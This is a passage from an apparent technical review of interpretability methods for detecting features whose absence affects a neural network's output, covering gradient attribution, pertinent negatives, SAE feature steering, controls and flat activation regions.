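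They tested the second point with 48 people and 45 features of InceptionV1, another image classifier. Participants saw six images that strongly excited a feature, then chose which of nine new images would excite it most and which would inhibit it most. Participants were good at finding the exciting image in all three layers tested, but they found the inhibiting image significantly more often in the first layer than in the middle or late ones. In the first layer, the inhibiting image tends to be a colour-reversed version of the exciting images, such as black above orange in place of orange above black.

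Hamblin and colleagues prefer to study "tense" images, which excite and inhibit a feature at once. For example, a banana detector should not activate on a duck's bill, and negative weights can cancel the excitation from features the bill shares with a banana. The border collie beside a Leonberger is a tense image for n. The ImageNet experiment partly answers their first objection, because pasting inhibiting patches into images that activate the neuron makes those images tense. It does less to answer the second, because three selected neurons are weaker evidence than 45 randomly chosen features. However, the networks were different, and predicting an inhibitor is harder than recognising one after the fact.

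Tense images have their own problem, the interference between unrelated features described in the previous section. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects cancelled. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images of dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles produced large positive and negative scores for many features, which suggests interference there too.

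A patch that lowers a neuron's activation may therefore show a relevant alternative or only a side effect of how the network packs its features together. Both count as encoded absences under the definition.

### A shortcut that works by absence

The most practical experiment uses the ISIC collection of skin lesion images, where benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. A classifier trained on these images can learn to classify by the patch instead of the lesion. The researchers exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

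A known correction penalises the network during training if the patch has a large attribution for the "benign" output. But the network can still learn that a patch lowers the "malignant" output, so that this output encodes the absence of a patch. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the patch's attribution for "malignant", computed on the benign images. This is attribution on images of another class, put to use in training. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes and five runs, was:

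| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A network trained on unbiased images also reached 0.81 on images without patches, and the researchers conclude that their strategy removes the bias. The last column suggests that some of it remains. With both penalties, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by how well the network did on unbiased data, which someone with only biased images could not do.

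The extra penalty still helped in every variation tested. When only half of the training images carried the bias, it raised accuracy on the reversed images from 0.46 to 0.64. For a vision transformer, the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60. The penalty also roughly doubled the computation, and the added computation grows with the number of classes.

### Noise in the negative scores

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so computing every output's attribution on the images of every other class is impractical. The researchers suggest first using minimisation to find candidate images. For each final-layer neuron in ResNet-50, they took the ten images containing the patches that activated it least and computed attributions only on those. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 on ten random images.

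Random images had almost two-thirds as much negative attribution as the candidates. The researchers explained this by similar inhibiting features in the random images and noise in integrated gradients. A negative score is therefore weak evidence by itself.

A stronger check is to add the suspected concept to an image and see whether both the attribution score and the activation change. When the researchers added a green pixel to images without one, the average "no green" output fell from 0.22 to −0.11, and the negative attribution rose from 0 to about 10. When they added a colourful patch to malignant lesions, the "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73. The negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469, so more than half of the final value was present before they added the patch.

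Even this check only approximates the definition, because removing a dog from a photograph means putting something in its place, and the replacement may also affect the neuron. The researchers also treat each concept as belonging to a single neuron, though they explain how to extend the method to directions in the activations. They didn't test language models, but suggest that the same kind of attribution could reveal which concepts inhibit a predicted word.

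### Pertinent negatives

An earlier paper, *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), looks for missing concepts by adding features to the input until the classifier's answer changes. It defines a "pertinent negative" as a smallest set of absent features whose presence would change the answer. The term comes from medicine. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

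Their main example is handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. The method looks for an addition δ that can brighten black pixels but not darken white ones, and it minimises

c·F(δ) + β·(sum of |δ|) + (sum of δ²) + γ·(reconstruction error)

F(δ) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so lowering it pushes the image towards another class. F stops falling once the other class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. The last term uses a network trained to reproduce ordinary digits and penalises an image that it reproduces poorly, which keeps the result looking like a digit. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. For an image of a 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

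Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time, which is expected because the search keeps only additions that change the class. Better evidence comes from a classifier that rates the fraud risk of invoices. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and agreed with the pertinent negatives 94.7% of the time. For instance, one low-risk invoice would have been riskier if the vendor had been in a high-risk country.

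Absence is clear in both examples because a black pixel has no ink and a warning sign on an invoice is either present or not. In a photograph, no pixel value clearly means absence. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value as "nothing", but Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* that a background can be any colour. Brightening the pixels of a dark object against a pale wall makes the object vanish, yet this would count as an addition under the method. Raising colour values can also produce unrealistic images.

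Luss and colleagues add concepts to an image instead of brightness. They use functions that measure attributes such as make-up or high cheekbones, and a network that generates realistic images. The search penalises removing attributes and favours adding only a few. It explained one face's "not smiling" label by the absence of high cheekbones. The penalty doesn't prevent every removal, and in one case the method removed a woman's fringe. For skin lesions, "smaller" and "lighter" count as additions, so what counts as absent depends on which end of each scale the researcher sets as zero.

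A pertinent negative also need not be an encoded absence. Suppose the outputs for "3" and "5" are 8 and 6, and adding a line raises "5" to 9 while "3" stays at 8. The prediction changes from "3" to "5", so the line is a pertinent negative, but it doesn't lower the "3" output, so that output doesn't encode the line's absence. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that alters the prediction. *What is Missing?* tested a counterfactual method on the green-pixel network. The method picked out the right pixel but couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

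### Changing the image or reading the gradient

All of these methods change the image, or choose another one, until the concept is present. The gradient score measures a feature's effect inside the network without changing the input. In the hand-built motion detector, the gradient of output 1 with respect to R is −1 even on the video with only left-to-right motion, so it reveals the inhibition without a second video. This works because R is the output of the unit for right-to-left motion, after the unit's threshold is applied. The threshold would block a gradient taken with respect to the pixels.

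Changing the image makes the concept appear at a strength the network produces in practice, past any threshold. But a Leonberger in a photograph also activates detectors for fur, ears and perhaps grass, so a fall in the neuron's activation can't be attributed to one feature. The gradient isolates a single feature, but it doesn't show whether any real image would activate that feature while the neuron is active.

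## Testing whether a proposed absent feature matters

A gradient ranking of absent features predicts how the metric would change if each feature were active. A researcher can check the top few dozen predictions by switching those features on and rerunning the network.

### Switching the feature on

The test should use strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary text. To find them, the researcher collects the feature's activations on a large sample of such text and notes, say, the median and the 95th percentile over the tokens where it is active. The researcher then adds the feature's decoder direction to the network's activations at several strengths up to the higher of these values, recording the metric each time. If the SAE uses JumpReLU, the lowest strength should be the feature's own threshold, since smaller nonzero activations never occur. The researcher should add the direction only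 at tokens where the feature might activate. For example, a feature for scams could plausibly activate on the word "client" in a question about payment, but probably not on every word of the question.

A plot of the metric against strength, with the gradient's straight-line prediction beside it, shows where the prediction fails. In the invented network, m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t, the three absent features change the metric as follows:

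| Feature | Predicted change at typical strength | Half typical strength | Typical strength | Twice typical strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | +6 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
| s | 0 | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| t | −6 | −3 | −6 | −12 |

The prediction is right for r and t and wrong for s. At typical strengths, r has a larger effect than s, but s has the larger effect at twice its typical strength. A test that uses only very high strengths can therefore rank the features incorrectly.

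Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, reduce the curve to one number, the smallest strength that produces an effect of a fixed size. They steered chat models with features related to refusal, at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, and looked for the lowest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features raised the rate that much, with a median strength of 3. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter version, only 54 of 100 did. This measure suits features that act only above a threshold, because it doesn't assume the effect grows steadily with strength. But they used the same strengths for every feature, and 5 may be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another.

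Strong steering can also break the model's output, and broken text can change a metric for reasons unrelated to the feature. Khan and colleagues discarded answers that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, about 24% of the results failed this check.

### Comparing with other features

A large effect is weak evidence that an absent feature matters if adding any vector of the same length would have caused it. The simplest comparison is with random absent features from the same dictionary, added at the same tokens. To test whether the feature's direction is special, the researcher should give all the added vectors the same length. To compare the features' likely effects in practice, the researcher should add each one at its own typical strength.

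Random directions are a weaker comparison than random features, and their effect depends on how the researcher draws them. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They therefore used the second kind and found that moving towards the activations from another text changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Two months later, Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in this result, after Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, had developed a better baseline that might explain much of the difference. The better baseline also removed an apparent anomaly in the effects of SAE reconstruction errors.

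Khan and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B show why such comparisons matter. All 300 features they tested raised the refusal rate by 10 points at some strength. They chose these features for their link to harmful requests, so the increase may be a real effect of the features. But their two controls only test how well the dictionary's geometry predicts the required strength, so they can't rule out that random features would also have raised refusals.

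Random features are also a weak baseline. A gradient ranking should beat other quick ways of choosing candidates, such as picking features whose labels sound relevant or features that are active on a contrast prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made this kind of comparison by steering with the top 100 features from two rankings. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features by how well their effect on the output matches the tokens they should promote. They compared discarding the low-scoring features with discarding random sets of the same size, so the improvement they report can't come merely from having fewer features.

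Other controls keep the same features but change the intervention. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* replaced the activations of the 100 neurons in Gemma-2-2B that had the highest activation-weighted scores with their values from another prompt. This moved the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Reversing the changes, shuffling them among the neurons or applying them at the wrong token sharply weakened or reversed the effect. For an absent feature, an easy control is to add it at an unrelated token.

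### Removing the suppressor

To test whether one feature suppresses another, the researcher has to ablate the suppressor and see whether the other feature becomes active. Switching on the suppressed feature directly shows what it would do, but not what keeps it off.

In the earlier example, removing the "known answer" feature k switched on the "can't answer" feature u, and the metric rose by 9. In a real network, k may also affect the metric in other ways, so the researcher should repeat the run with k removed and u held at zero. In the example, the metric then stays at its original value, which shows that the whole effect passes through u. If half of the effect had remained, k's suppression of u would have explained only the other half.

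The control for ablating k is to ablate other active features of similar strength. If u also comes on after those ablations, the effect is not specific to k. If u stays off when k is removed, it is worth ablating similar features as a group before giving up the claim.

### How a high score can mislead

Multiplying the gradient by a feature's typical strength assumes that the slope at zero stays constant up to that strength. The plot shows whether the effect instead levels off or reverses, as it did on the hugging prompt in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured how well gradients predict the effect of random changes to GPT-2's activations. Changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. The gradient generally predicted the effect better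 than the size of the change did, but its advantage was clearest for small changes and in later layers. There is therefore most reason to doubt a high score in an early layer for a feature that typically activates strongly.

If a feature's effect were linear, doubling the feature and ablating it would also have equal and opposite effects. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, cite an experiment by Lindsey in which ablating a feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it. Weakening the feature affected the output almost as much as removing it. So the effect of ablating a feature on one prompt is a poor estimate of the effect of adding it to another.

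The plot does not show whether the feature could have been active in that context. For example, a feature for Portuguese legal documents might steer an answer about a Python function smoothly and strongly, and match the gradient's prediction at every strength. To find out whether the feature could realistically be active there, the researcher has to look at inputs. They can search a large collection of text for passages like the prompt and count how often the feature is active in them, or edit the prompt in small, natural ways and see whether any edit activates it.

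Similar features can all score highly for the same effect. If the gradient has length 1 and points along one feature's direction, that feature scores 1, and a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it scores 0.9. Both will pass a steering test, since adding either one adds most of the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. It suggests improving the usual selection methods by using such "split" features, among which the SAE has divided one concept.

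If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, steering along one at strength α also moves the network by about αc along the other. Khan and colleagues found that features with close neighbours needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between neighbour closeness and required strength was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 at the same layer of the 9B model, but only about −0.2 in Llama. This is consistent with neighbours contributing to the effect of steering, but doesn't prove it. To check a particular feature, a researcher can substitute its neighbours one at a time. If they work equally well, the claim should be about the group. The researcher can also subtract the part of the direction that the neighbours share and test the remainder.

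A feature can also rank high when it is only the nearest match to a concept the dictionary lacks. Signs of this are that the feature's label fits its effect badly and that the effect is much weaker than that of a direction built for the concept, such as the average difference in activations between texts with and without it. Olmo and colleagues argue that SAEs tend to miss features that add little to the activations, even if the network's output depends heavily on them, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately.

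### Low scores and flat regions

Feature s has a gradient of zero but raises the metric by 5 at its typical strength. Measurements on language models suggest that flat stretches followed by abrupt changes are common, at least when researchers alter a token's whole activation vector.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations from two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They inserted each blend after the first layer and measured how far the model's final activations moved. As the blend shifted from the first prompt to the second, the final activations hardly changed, then jumped, then stayed nearly constant. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In an untrained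 network, the final activations changed at an almost constant rate.

In the smallest model, prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", also gave nearly straight lines. This suggests that attribution patching's linear estimate should be more accurate when the prompts are closely matched. In larger models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller.

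These flat regions can be wide. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated GPT-2's activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. To rotate the activations that far, an added perpendicular vector must be 84% as long as the activation vector, and a single SAE feature is usually much shorter. Feature directions may change the output at smaller angles than random directions do, but many absent features could activate at full strength without moving the activations out of the flat region.

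Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, traced the flatness in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward layers. Holding those layers' outputs constant removed the flat regions, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each additional layer between the intervention and the measurement made the flat regions flatter and the jump steeper. Gradient scores for features in early layers are therefore more likely to miss threshold effects, particularly if the metric is the final output rather than a direction a few layers later.

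Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as a notable exception to the pattern. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a different method and observed flat regions in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They also asked whether the network treats features differently from other directions. They measured how far they had to rotate the activations before the output changed by a set amount, first along each of two directions and then along an equal mixture of the two. They summarised the results with an exponent p, where

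ratio of mixture to single direction = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

if both single directions need the same rotation. (The ratio compares the sines of the two angles.) With p = 2, the ratio is 1 and the mixture works as well as either direction alone. A higher p means that the mixture needs a larger rotation. For SAE features, the average p was 2.28, and for random directions it was 2.03. An exponent of 2.28 gives a ratio of about 1.04, so the network's preference for single features is consistent but small. The 33 SAE features were also the most active ones in a sample of text, so the result may not hold for features that are rarely on.

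One explanation is that the network corrects errors by ignoring small amounts of a feature, which would protect it from interference between features. If so, the gradient at zero is low for the same reason that the feature matters at full strength. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention other explanations, such as general robustness that the network learns in training.

The only sure way to find a feature like s is to switch it on at full strength. Researchers can't do this for a whole dictionary, but they can test a random sample of the low-scoring features. If none of 300 has a large effect, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the low-scoring features do. In a dictionary of a million features, that could still be about 10,000 features. Testing every feature that is active on a similar prompt makes more sense, because that list is far shorter and more relevant.

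Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial GPT-2 activations from SAE features and found that they lacked the flat regions that surround real activations. A network may therefore respond differently to a feature added by hand for a test than to one activated by the text. Editing the text to activate the feature is a useful second test, although it changes other features too.

### Which features steer well

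A clear label is weak evidence that a feature will pass the test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. To score each SAE's interpretability, a language model described its features, then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each feature. To score steering, another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

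Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative for those with 500 or more. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't directly measure whether a well-labelled feature steers better than other features in the same SAE.

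The study's selection rule amplifies one feature at a time and measures how much the model's confidence changes. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the few most likely next tokens, with its sign reversed. The rule favours features with the largest change in either direction. Average steering scores, out of 2, were:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
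| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The study reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these figures give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. Averaging over individual SAEs might produce a different number. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which probably inflates both methods' scores. Even the best scores are far below 2. Among the selected features, the link with interpretability disappeared, with a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement from selection.

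This rule would need two changes to work on absent features. As the study describes it, the rule multiplies a feature's activation, which leaves an absent feature at zero, so the researcher would have to add a fixed amount instead. The rule also finds features that change the next token in any way, so to support a claim about a particular answer, the researcher would have to check for a change in the metric for that answer.

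Olmo and colleagues tried to improve the dictionary itself. A common type of SAE keeps only the k features with the highest activations for each token. Theirs chooses the k features by

activation + β × activation × |gradient score|

where the metric is the model's loss and β is a large constant. They tested it by adding features to GPT-2 Small in arbitrary contexts, where most of them were presumably off. On average, a feature raised the probability of the tokens it was most associated with by over five times as much as a feature from the ordinary SAE did. The strongest features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the new dictionary had fewer features with no effect. The selection still multiplies by the activation, so it gives no extra training to a feature on texts where its absence is what matters.

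Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens that the feature directly promotes. The method requires no text, so it works equally well for absent features, and researchers can use the result to write down a prediction before steering. In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent set of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last.

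To check the predictions, Liu and Deng ablated features with coherent tokens where they were most active and compared each with another feature of equal decoder length that was active at the same token. The feature with coherent tokens had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is strong evidence that the predictions hold for active features, and the test would be easy to repeat on absent features by switching them on. The remaining features may still matter by acting through later layers. Some of them had large effects on the next layer's attention patterns.

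### What a successful test proves

If a feature changes the metric at realistic strengths, and by more than comparable features do, it can change the output on that prompt. This doesn't show that the network itself uses the direction as a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give the same caution about readable steering results, such as the story about a man with no money for food that they got by steering Gemma-2-9B towards poverty.

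Passing this test does not show that the feature's absence explains the original answer, because many irrelevant features would also pass. Citing a feature's absence as a reason also requires a plausible input that would have activated the feature.

Suppose a model answers a question about getting a client to pay, and switching on a scam feature makes it refuse. The researcher could reword the question so that the client never received the service. If the scam feature comes on and the model refuses, the researcher can then ablate the feature on the new question. If the model now answers, the feature was responsible for that refusal, and it is reasonable to say that the model answered the original question partly because nothing in it suggested a scam. If the model still refuses, something else in the new wording was enough to cause the refusal, and the steering result is weak evidence about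 why the model answered the original question.

The researcher has to judge how much the second input may differ from the original. The case is convincing if the feature activates after a change of a few words that real users might well have written. If it activates only after the researcher rewrites the whole question, its absence from the original is no more informative than the absence of any other topic.
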